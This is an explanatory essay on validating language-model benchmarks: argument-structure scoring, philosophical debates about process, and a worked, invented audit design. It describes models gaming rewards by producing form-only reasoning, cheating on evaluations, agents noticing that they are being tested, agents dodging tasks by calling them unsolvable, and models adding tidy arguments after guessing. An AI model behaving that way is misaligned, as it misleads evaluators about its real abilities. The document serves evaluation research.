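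*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) labels the parts of an argument instead of problem-solving strategies. Six of its eight labels come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of arguments. These include claims, evidence, warrants (reasoning that connects evidence to a claim) and qualifiers (expressions of certainty or doubt). The other two, monitoring and evaluation, draw on the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people keep track of their own thinking.

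A small classifier labels every sentence, and a formula turns the labels into a score:

TRACE = 0.7V + 0.3C, with C = ½ × ((good − bad) / total + 1).

V measures how closely the labels on each sentence match a list of approved combinations. C depends on the transitions between sentences. For example, going from a warrant to a claim counts as good, while going from monitoring to a qualifier counts as bad because it suggests hesitation. If a trace has a V of 0.6 and ten transitions (five good, one bad and four neutral), C is ½ × (0.4 + 1) = 0.7 and the score is 0.42 + 0.21 = 0.63.

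Kim and Yang applied this to 26,320 traces from 7 models on 39 benchmarks. Across the 273 model-benchmark pairs, accuracy had a correlation of 0.741 with the average score and −0.147 with trace length.

That correlation looks stronger than it is. Kim and Yang tried every combination of good and bad transitions and kept the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy. If they chose it using the same 39 benchmarks, as seems likely, the figure is partly a result of that choice. Benchmark difficulty could also explain much of the correlation, because models get more answers right on easy benchmarks and probably hesitate less on them too.

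The score is much less useful for comparing models on the same benchmark, because much of it seems to reflect a model's writing style. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, all seven models answered 95% to 99% correctly, but their average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.75. On the 2024 AIME competition, Qwen-Turbo solved 80% of the problems and had an average score of 0.564, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 37% and had an average score of 0.590.

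Labeling errors add to the problem. Three researchers labeled 400 sentences to check the classifier, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.672. The classifier found 54% of the warrants they marked and 63% of the claims. If those errors are independent, it correctly labels both ends of a warrant-to-claim transition only about a third of the time (0.54 × 0.63 ≈ 0.34). Researchers can correct overall rates for known errors, as with judges of shortcuts on science questions, but the error rates may vary with a model's writing style.

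Kim and Yang also tested the TRACE score as a reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose from 74.75% to 77.86% when they rewarded right answers and longer reasoning, and to 84.69% when they also rewarded a high TRACE score. This suggests that the score measures something useful for learning.

When the TRACE score was the only reward, the model's reasoning shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. When the reward also included length, but still not correct answers, the model wrote well-structured reasoning that had nothing to do with the facts of the problem.

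To test more directly whether a step matters, Li and colleagues suggest changing the outcome of a check in the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. They didn't run this test, and neither did Gandhi and colleagues or Kim and Yang. Their causal evidence comes from prompting and training, so it concerns a model's general behavior rather than the steps behind particular answers.

### Was it the strategy the item was meant to elicit?

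A label such as "verification" describes what a model did, but not whether it was an acceptable way to solve the item. Most of these schemes would have labeled a model's confirmation that thallium sulfate is 81% metal as "verification", a behavior that tends to go with right answers. But Ren and colleagues counted the solution as a hack because the model hadn't ruled out other salts.

The legitimacy of enumeration, or trying candidates one by one, also depends on the item, so the label alone isn't enough to judge it. *AALC* (2025) includes enumeration instead of backward chaining among the four behaviors it looks for in mathematical reasoning. Ren and colleagues list it among the strategies that can bypass the skill being tested.

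A low TRACE score on a right answer could be a useful warning. Kim and Yang treat such cases, which include lucky guesses and answers recalled from memory, as failures of the score, but a tester looking for answers reached in unintended ways would want to find them. The score would still miss a model that remembers an answer and then writes a tidy argument for it.

Judging whether a model used the intended strategy requires knowing what each item is supposed to test. In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI used a method better suited to this: it had mathematicians read the traces that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. An expert reader can tell whether a model found the key idea or guessed the answer without it, which counting general behaviors can't establish. But experts can't read thousands of traces, and their judgments still depend on the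 written reasoning being faithful to how the model reached its answer.

They also need access to that reasoning, which most companies don't show, so Kim and Yang relied mostly on open models. The newest models in their study and in Li and colleagues' date from late 2025, so neither study shows which strategies today's leading models use.

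## Must a model solve items the way people do?

Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviors that expert human problem solvers use, and Beger and colleagues compared models' rules for abstract puzzles with people's. But a model could solve a problem well by a method that no person would use. Philosophers and test theorists disagree about whether using such a method should affect what we conclude from the model's score.

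### Why the process might matter

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which the machine's side makes sense. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

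The machine would respond sensibly to anything anyone could type, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

Block's argument rules out at least one kind of process as a source of intelligent behavior, but leaves many others open, including nonhuman ones. Block also imagines Martians who behave just like us, write for our journals and enjoy our movies. If psychologists discovered that Martian minds work very differently from ours, Block says, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that Martians aren't intelligent.

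*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine isn't intelligent but argues that its linguistic behavior shows this, rather than its internal processes. The disagreement matters less for benchmarks than it seems to, because nobody could build a complete list of answers. A table of sums for all pairs of numbers with up to three digits needs a million entries. For numbers with up to 20 digits, it needs 10⁴⁰, far more than any computer can store. If a model without tools reliably adds randomly chosen 20-digit numbers, we know it isn't looking up the sums, even if we know nothing else about its method. Block's machine would pass any test with altered items because its list would include them, but real systems that rely on memory fail such tests because their lists have gaps.

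A theory of validity from psychology also makes the process central. According to Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. They want validation research to study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how that attribute relates to others.

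In the earlier example of the sum from 1 to 100, if none of the students have seen the problem before, those who are better at spotting structure are more likely to solve it, but if they have all memorized 5,050, that skill doesn't affect their marks. The same item can therefore measure the skill in one group and not in another. This is a serious problem for benchmarks, because developers train their models on different data and outsiders rarely know what it contains.

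Lin applies the causal condition to questionnaires about feelings. A model's answers may form a neat statistical pattern, but human anxiety requires a lasting self and an experience of time, and nobody has established that models have either.

The causal account doesn't require a human process either, unless the attribute itself is a human process. For example, any mechanism that finds structure in a sum counts if the attribute is the ability to find it, but most mechanisms don't count if the attribute is the short-term memory that people use for mental arithmetic. Testers therefore have to say which attribute they intend to measure.

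### The case against a human standard

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model's solution can't be general if its strategy differs from people's. In their view, competence depends on how general and flexible the method is. For example, a model that has learned a general algorithm for addition is competent even if no person adds that way, while a model that relies on a giant table of memorized sums isn't, because it can't handle new ones.

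They consider the objection that human thinking must be the right standard because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from text people wrote. They reply that human abilities are a sensible guide to what to look for in a model, but not requirements it has to meet. This is a good reply if the question is whether a method works, but it is less convincing if someone has said the model has a human ability, because then the comparison with people is part of the claim.

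Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, argues that critics often compare machines with an idealized picture of people, a bias Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". The same bias has affected research on animals. In some studies, children took a test on a familiar caregiver's lap, while chimpanzees took it with strangers behind Plexiglas. Researchers overlooked the difference because they assumed that human performance couldn't depend on such things.

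Buckner replies in the same way to the charge that neural networks exploit their rewards without learning the real task. In one well-known case, a network playing a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect bonuses and never finished the race. But people playing *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours building and dismantling thousands of copper statues, because each one earned a little experience. We conclude from this that the game's designers got the rewards wrong, not that the players misunderstood the game.

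Buckner also cites experiments on "choice blindness", which support Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about people's explanations. Researchers ask people to choose something, distract them, and then hand them an option they didn't choose. Most readily explain why they chose it. So a model that misdescribes its own reasoning is more like us than it may seem.

Buckner wrote about networks that recognize images and play games. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) extends his point to grammar tests, where researchers may expect near-perfect accuracy from a model while dismissing people's mistakes as slips.

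These are good reasons to measure what people do before saying that a model behaves differently from them. But they don't make the scores more valid. If people and models both answer reading questions without using the passage, the test overstates how well both can read.

### Fair comparisons

Unequal test conditions can also make a model look worse than it is. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form but has slipped. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface.

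The distinction applies in both directions. Most of the evidence about unintended routes concerns performance without competence. Firestone is more interested in competence without performance, and describes three ways to make a comparison between people and machines fairer:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make an image network call it a dog, although people see no difference. Researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would still fool them. The changes they found made the cat look like a dog to people too, at least when they saw it briefly.
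- Give people the machine's limits. Some networks label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from the network's own list of labels, they agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
- Fit the task to each. People can recognize an object from a small patch of a picture down to a certain size, below which they suddenly fail. Networks seemed to get worse only gradually, but the researchers had selected the patches for people. On patches selected for networks, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too.

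A fair comparison can also confirm a difference between people and models. Researchers trained nine image networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned nothing useful from a million. Firestone found no unfair condition that would explain this. We can learn little about current models from such old networks, but the case shows that unfair testing doesn't explain every failure.

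Language models have benefited from the same kind of check. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf describe, people did better than models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability. Sometimes the test demands an extra skill. For example, a researcher can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better, or can compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. The second method often gives better results, although the model's knowledge of grammar is the same. In other cases, the model has too little computation. One experimental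 model can repeat its internal processing as many times as researchers allow. Researchers gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big." The model favored "jars" after a few repetitions but correctly favored "glow sticks" when allowed more.

Without a check, someone defending a model could attribute almost any failure to something other than the skill being tested. For example, models do worse on letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?) when researchers shuffle the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that models lack a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which models do badly without tools. Researchers can check this reply by letting the model count with a short program. If it then solves the shuffled puzzles, counting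 was the obstacle.

By Firestone's standard, the ConceptARC comparison is incomplete until people also solve the puzzles presented as digits. But some uses of a score don't require a fair comparison. If a job involves counting, an employer has little reason to care that a model would have succeeded without having to count.

### Is a network of correlations enough?

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends an older approach that relies much less on the process behind the answers. In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed defining a construct by its place in a "nomological network", a web of predicted relations to other constructs and to things we can observe. To measure reasoning in models, Freiesleben suggests four steps:

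1. Start from the best theory of human abilities, and write down how reasoning should relate to narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence, and to other abilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each narrow task, and check that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and see how it correlates with other scores across many models. For example, it should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.
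4. If the results don't fit, revise the benchmarks or the network.

Freiesleben prefers this to the causal account because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than just behave as if it reasoned. Defenders of the causal account could reply that interpretability researchers have found parts of networks that cause particular behaviors, which suggests that abilities exist inside models. Freiesleben answers that these findings are fragmentary and mostly concern narrow matters, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, facts about Paris, or how a model adds. Nobody has found a comparable mechanism for reasoning as a whole.

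That description of the evidence is fair, but it is an objection to applying the causal account to broad abilities, and benchmarks can also measure narrow ones. Researchers can already trace part of how a model adds two numbers, so it makes sense to ask whether that mechanism produces its score on sums.

Borsboom and colleagues have objected to the network approach, arguing that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that if an ability does cause the scores, the predicted correlations should appear, so finding them is at least a necessary condition. If no such cause exists, correlations that fit the theory still give us some reason to describe models in the terms of human psychology.

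Memorization can also produce the predicted correlations. If larger models have memorized more of every benchmark, their scores on reasoning and working memory tests will rise together even if no model does any reasoning.

Failed predictions are also hard to interpret. Stronger models may well be better at most things, including tests of emotional intelligence, so a prediction that scores on those tests won't correlate with scores on a reasoning benchmark could fail for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. Freiesleben acknowledges that a mismatch may come from a flaw in either the benchmark or the theory, and would often suspect the benchmark first. That is reasonable while benchmarks are poor, but it makes it harder for evidence to count against the theory.

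### What someone concludes from the score

The disagreement is easier to settle once we ask what a score is supposed to show. Block describes a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. If Jones loses one game, he wins the other, and if one is a draw, so is the other. He therefore always scores one point out of two, an excellent result against such opponents.

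| Conclusion from a score | Is it true of Jones? | What would support it for a model |
|---|---|---|
| It will do well on more items like these | Yes | A large, representative sample of items |
| It will do well on altered or new items | No | Evidence that its method generalizes |
| It has a named human ability | No | Evidence that it resembles people in the way the name implies |

Jones will do just as well against the next pair of grandmasters, and we can predict this from his results without knowing how he gets them. For a benchmark, the prediction depends on statistical conditions that Freiesleben lists: the items should be a representative sample, the test should be independent of the models that take it, and there should be enough items. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 randomly drawn items correctly, its accuracy on the whole pool is probably within

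1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000) ≈ 0.028,

or about 3 percentage points, of 70%. This holds for an accepted strategy, a lucky cue or a method nobody understands.

It is hard to know whether future items will be like these. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 items had leaked into the training data, and the model got all of those right but only 300 of the other 600. We should then expect it to get 50% on items that haven't leaked. Evidence about the process could reveal the problem, but testing the model on new items would be more direct.

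Doing well on altered or new items requires a method that keeps working when conditions change. Jones's method fails as soon as he faces a single opponent. BERT tended to predict entailment from shared words, and this failed in much the same way when McCoy and colleagues wrote sentence pairs that shared words without entailment.

Resemblance to human methods is neither necessary nor sufficient for a method to generalize. AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts how proteins fold, outperformed experienced human modelers in a competition that used structures that weren't yet public, so it couldn't have memorized the answers. Buckner suggests that such networks may detect patterns too complex for human intuition. By contrast, students who answer reading questions without the passage use a human method that won't help them understand a book.

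Researchers often don't need to examine a model's method to show that it doesn't generalize. Lin describes a study in which GPT models seemed to have humanlike moral preferences, such as saving more lives. When other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of those preferences reversed, so the original answers didn't come from a stable moral view.

It is harder to show that a method does generalize, because nobody can test every change. Process evidence can suggest which changes to try. If we know that Jones copies moves, for example, we will want to see him play a single opponent. Process evidence can also justify predictions about changes nobody has tried. If we know that a model multiplies by a general algorithm, we have reason to expect it to multiply numbers it has never seen, at least until they become too long for it to handle.

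Someone making a claim about a model has to show that it resembles people only if the claim credits it with a named human ability. How close the resemblance must be depends on what they want the name to imply. When we hear that a person reasons well, we expect other abilities that usually accompany reasoning in people. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. A manager who hears that a model "reasons like an expert" might therefore wrongly trust it to keep track of a long negotiation. To justify the manager's expectation, a developer would have to show that the model's abilities occur together as they do in people. A nomological network tests for this pattern, which a model can show without working like a brain.

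Lin treats studying how people think as the most demanding use of a language model in psychology, because the model has to match people's answers and its internal computations also have to be informative about human ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding without carrying digits may be a good way to get sums right, but it would be a poor model of a child doing column addition.

Developers can avoid much of this burden if they report only that a model solves colored-grid puzzles. If they claim that it reasons abstractly as humans do, a rule that depends on which color has the larger number is evidence against that claim, even when the rule produces the right grid.

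## How should a benchmark's process evidence be gathered and reported?

Suppose a team has written 1,000 problems to test whether models can find structure in unfamiliar sums. One of them asks for

1/(1×2) + 1/(2×3) + 1/(3×4) + … + 1/(99×100).

Each term 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so everything in the sum cancels except 1 − 1/100, or 99/100. But a model can instead add up the first few terms, get 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and guess that the pattern continues. A model without tools gets 800 of the 1,000 problems right, and the team wants to know how many of those answers came from finding the structure. The benchmark and its results are invented.

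### The claim and the list of strategies

The team should first write down what it wants to conclude from the score. For example, the claim that a model "finds structure in sums it hasn't seen" rules out guessing from three cases, while the claim that it "gets sums right" allows it. The claim is still too vague if two colleagues read it and disagree about whether adding all 99 terms one by one counts.

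The claim also determines which audit errors matter. Kirgis and colleagues point out that someone looking for a few dangerous incidents can check each flagged case by hand, so the main risk is missing some. A team estimating how common a behavior is must also worry about false alarms.

Next, the problem writers list the accepted strategies for each problem and the unintended routes they can foresee. They should do this before reading any solutions, as in the SAT study. But Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend reading transcripts by hand before settling on the exact question, since nobody can foresee everything in them. The team can do both by drafting the list, reading 50 solutions, revising the list, and leaving those 50 out of the audit. Dubois and colleagues also suggest an "other" category for behavior that fits no definition,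 and if many answers end up there, the list is incomplete.

### Which records to keep

An auditor needs everything the model received and produced. Kirgis and colleagues add the grader's input, instructions and decision, because the grader can also be wrong. For the sums, the team keeps the exact prompt, the model version and settings, the chain of thought if available, the solution and the score.

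For agents, the team should also keep all tool outputs. Dubois and colleagues mention that in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark". This revealed that the task was a test, and researchers discovered the problem only later. If labelers often have to answer "can't tell", the team probably failed to keep a record the labelers need.

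### Which answers to read, and how many

The team randomly draws 200 of the 800 correct answers and 50 of the 200 wrong ones. The wrong answers show how often the model found the structure but got the last subtraction wrong. They also help show whether an unintended route leads to correct answers. As Kirgis and colleagues note, cheating that occurs almost entirely in failed runs does little to inflate a score.

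Dubois and colleagues also recommend looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps. This is a good way to discover routes to an answer, but those successes must not count toward the estimated rate, because the team picked them for looking suspicious.

Suppose 30 of the 200 correct answers came from guessing the pattern. The rate is 15%. For a share p found in n answers, the Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty from sampling, is

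(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from about 11% to 21%. This treats the problems as a sample from a larger supply of similar ones.

| Correct answers read | Unintended route | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9 | 8% to 26% |
| 200 | 30 | 11% to 21% |
| 400 | 60 | 12% to 19% |

Reading 60 answers is enough to show that the problem isn't negligible, and going from 200 to 400 doubles the work for a modest gain in precision. Comparing models takes larger samples. If the team reads 200 answers from each of two models and finds rates of 15% and 10%, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so it could easily be chance.

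### When an audit finds nothing

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGORA*, read all 413 correct runs by the two strongest models they tested, looking for agents that had read the answer somewhere or reached it without the intended reasoning, and found none. Their benchmark has 362 questions about large collections of workplace documents, and each answer is a single number. GPT-5.5 got 198 right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 215.

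If the runs were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be

1 − 0.05^(1/413) ≈ 0.7%,

because at any higher rate, 413 runs without a single case would happen less than 5% of the time. But both models answered the same questions. If a shortcut is a feature of a question, a second run on that question adds little evidence. Gemini alone solved 215 questions, and no model solved 56 of the 362, so the correct runs cover between 215 and 306 different questions. The bound is then between 1.0% and 1.4%.

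The bound also covers only routes that the inspectors could recognize. A figure that an agent remembered and then confirmed in the documents would be especially hard to spot. If the inspectors would have noticed only half of the cases, the bound doubles. Guo and colleagues don't say how many people read each run or how often they agreed.

Other evidence supports their conclusion. The agents had no internet access, and the researchers had dropped questions that a model could answer without the documents. GPT-5.5's 198 correct runs used a median of 12 tool calls, and only two used five or fewer. On one question, GPT-5.5 got the right growth rate, 51%, by writing a program that kept track of table headers and dropped incomplete years. Models that just searched for matching text got 151%. The researchers also argue that models would have solved more questions if a shortcut had been available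 throughout the benchmark. That is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut that works on a few questions.

Graduate researchers checked the answer key on 40 questions. They first answered without seeing the key and got 82.5% right, then worked through the reference solutions and confirmed all 40 answers. By the same calculation, up to about 7% of the full key could still be wrong. The check could also have missed errors in those 40 answers, because people who follow a reference solution may repeat its mistakes.

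### Two experts and a judge model

Two experts independently label the solution to each sampled sum. They shouldn't know which model wrote the solution, how the other expert labeled it or how a judge model labeled it. The team shuffles solutions with right and wrong final answers together so that a correct answer doesn't make the experts more lenient.

Suppose both experts label 24 of the 200 correct answers "unintended" and 164 "accepted", and they disagree on the other 12, of which each expert calls six unintended. They agree on 94% of the answers, and Cohen's kappa is 0.76. After discussion, they count six of the disputed answers as unintended, which gives the total of 30. The team should also report that the rate would be 12% if none of the disputed answers counted and 18% if all of them did, because the sampling interval doesn't include this uncertainty.

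Ren and colleagues asked their single labelers to review their own work, but a second expert adds more, since self-review mainly catches slips. If the two experts disagree mostly about one strategy, the written criteria are probably unclear, and the team should fix them and label a fresh sample.

A judge model can extend the audit to the remaining answers and to other models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) explains in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* that it had run too many evaluations for people to read every transcript. CAISI also warns that spot checks can miss rare behavior. If 1% of runs involve cheating, someone who reads 50 random transcripts has a 61% chance of seeing no cheating.

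CAISI had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported. This makes the reported cases credible but doesn't reveal any that the judge model missed. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend that people also read a sample of the transcripts in which the judge found nothing. They suggest requiring the judge to cite the passage behind its verdict, since judges sometimes flag something that isn't in the transcript. They also suggest repeating the validation whenever the judge model changes.

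Dubois and colleagues consider it an open question how many labels this requires. The number of unintended routes among the labels matters as much as the total. If the judge catches 24 of the 30 unintended routes the team found, its catch rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 63% to 90%. Labeling more of the answers that the judge flagged would narrow the interval, but the team would then have to weight those answers when estimating the overall rate, because it deliberately oversampled them.

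High agreement doesn't guarantee that categories are well defined. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, a judge sorted agents' refusals into four categories with 99.0% accuracy. The researchers still had to widen one definition after reading the results, because some agents had avoided the task by declaring it unsolvable.

### Closing the route and running the test again

The labels show how the model reached its answers, but not whether it could have found the structure if guessing had failed. To find out, the team rewrites the 200 problems so that the first few cases no longer suggest the answer. The example becomes

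1/(1×3) + 1/(2×4) + 1/(3×5) + … + 1/(98×100).

The terms still cancel when each is split into ½(1/k − 1/(k + 2)), but the running totals are now 1/3, 11/24 and 21/40, which show no obvious pattern.

The new version is also a little harder, so a lower score alone would not show that closing the route had any effect. The 170 problems that the model solved by an accepted strategy provide a comparison. Suppose the model solves 153 of these in their rewritten form (90%), but only 12 of the 30 where it had guessed (40%). If the second group had fallen only as much as the first, the model would have solved 27 of the 30, so closing the route accounts for about 15 lost answers. That is 7.5% of the 200, or about 60 of the original 800 correct answers.

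This estimate assumes that rewriting made both groups of items harder by the same amount. The team can check this by giving people both the original and rewritten items. If the model does equally badly on both groups, the rewriting probably affected its scores more by changing the difficulty than by removing the shortcut. The team should also read some of the new solutions, in case the model has found another way to guess.

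### How the audit itself can go wrong

If the score doesn't change at all, the rewritten problems may never have reached the model. This happened to Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, who altered items from five safety benchmarks and tested two small models on them. They describe the bugs in their own code:

| What went wrong | What the results seemed to show |
|---|---|
| The code changed the answer labels, but the scoring program built its prompts without the change | Labels make no difference |
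| A text-matching rule could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong | Formatting changes the model's answers |
| The scoring program counted the stereotyped sentence as correct | A 99% score that looked like fairness but meant the opposite |
| The code resampled original and altered items separately, although they came in pairs | Unreliable error bars |
| The analysis treated a bias test like a knowledge test | A model that ignores a person's background looks like evidence of a broken test |

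Fixing an earlier bug introduced another. The new scoring program looked for two words among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. Usually neither word was there, so the program returned the same default answer, and edits to the wording appeared to have exactly zero effect. Li and colleagues noticed the bug only when they inspected the raw probabilities.

Li and colleagues don't claim that other kinds of audit fail in the same ways, and two models are too few to show how common such bugs are. But the rerun with rewritten sums is the kind of test they studied, so the team should print the exact prompts the model received, read some raw outputs next to their scores, and compare each problem with its rewritten version. They also ask auditors to publish a record of every bug, including the wrong result it produced, how much the fix changed that result, and whether an earlier repair had caused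 it.

### What to publish

The team can now report three scores:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80% |
| Correct answers by an accepted strategy | 68% (64% to 71%) |
| Estimated score with pattern guessing closed | 74% |

The second is Ren and colleagues' derivation-adjusted accuracy, 80% × 0.85. Its interval includes only the uncertainty about the 15% rate. The third is higher because the model could solve some of the problems it had guessed on. Readers need the second to know how the model earned its score and the third to predict how it will do when guessing fails.

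Outsiders also need the data behind these scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends that evaluators publish each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. The paper's archive, OpenEval, contains 10.7 million responses from 444 models. For process evidence, the team should add the experts' individual labels and the judge's verdicts so others can dispute them.

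In one of the paper's analyses, such data revealed a pattern that overall scores would have hidden. A task from the bAbI benchmark is supposed to test simple deduction with questions about which animal another animal fears. When the researchers grouped items by which models tended to get them right, the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 items whose answer was "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 "wolf" items fell into another. Differences between models therefore came partly from a preference for certain animals.

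Published items end up in training data, and publishing their solutions would make the problem worse. The paper suggests keeping some items private, giving access only to verified researchers, or waiting until an evaluation cycle is over to release them. These are sensible precautions, but the paper acknowledges that they have not yet been shown to work. It also argues that the extra work is manageable because the responses already exist and mostly need converting and checking.

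### Closed models and the cost of experts

For many leading models, the team would get only a summary of the chain of thought, but it can still label the written solution and rerun the test with rewritten problems. Kirgis and colleagues propose that developers who cite trade secrets give independent evaluators restricted access to full transcripts. Until developers do so, the team should say which records it had for each model and avoid ranking models by labels based on different kinds of records.

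Expert time is the other obstacle. If each solution takes 20 minutes to judge, two experts need a combined 133 hours to judge 200 answers from one model. The team could have the second expert label only 60 of the answers, which would still expose serious disagreement, or it could judge fewer answers overall and accept a wider interval. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than paying for additional runs. This is plausible when nobody has read the logs yet, but they give no cost figures to support it.

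### Criteria that models can learn

Models could also learn from published criteria to write reasoning that only looks right. If developers reward solutions that a judge accepts, a model could keep guessing 99/100 from the first three totals and then add the standard argument about canceling terms. Rewarding form alone had a similar effect in Kim and Yang's training experiment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checklist does not protect against gaming.

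The team could publish the general rules with worked examples, because keeping the criteria secret would make the labels impossible to check. It could still hold back some problems and their lists of accepted strategies. It should also repeat the rerun for each new model, because adding an argument after a guess doesn't make a wrong guess correct. If the share of flagged answers falls from one model to the next but closing the route still lowers the score by as many points, the newer model has probably learned to present its guesses better.
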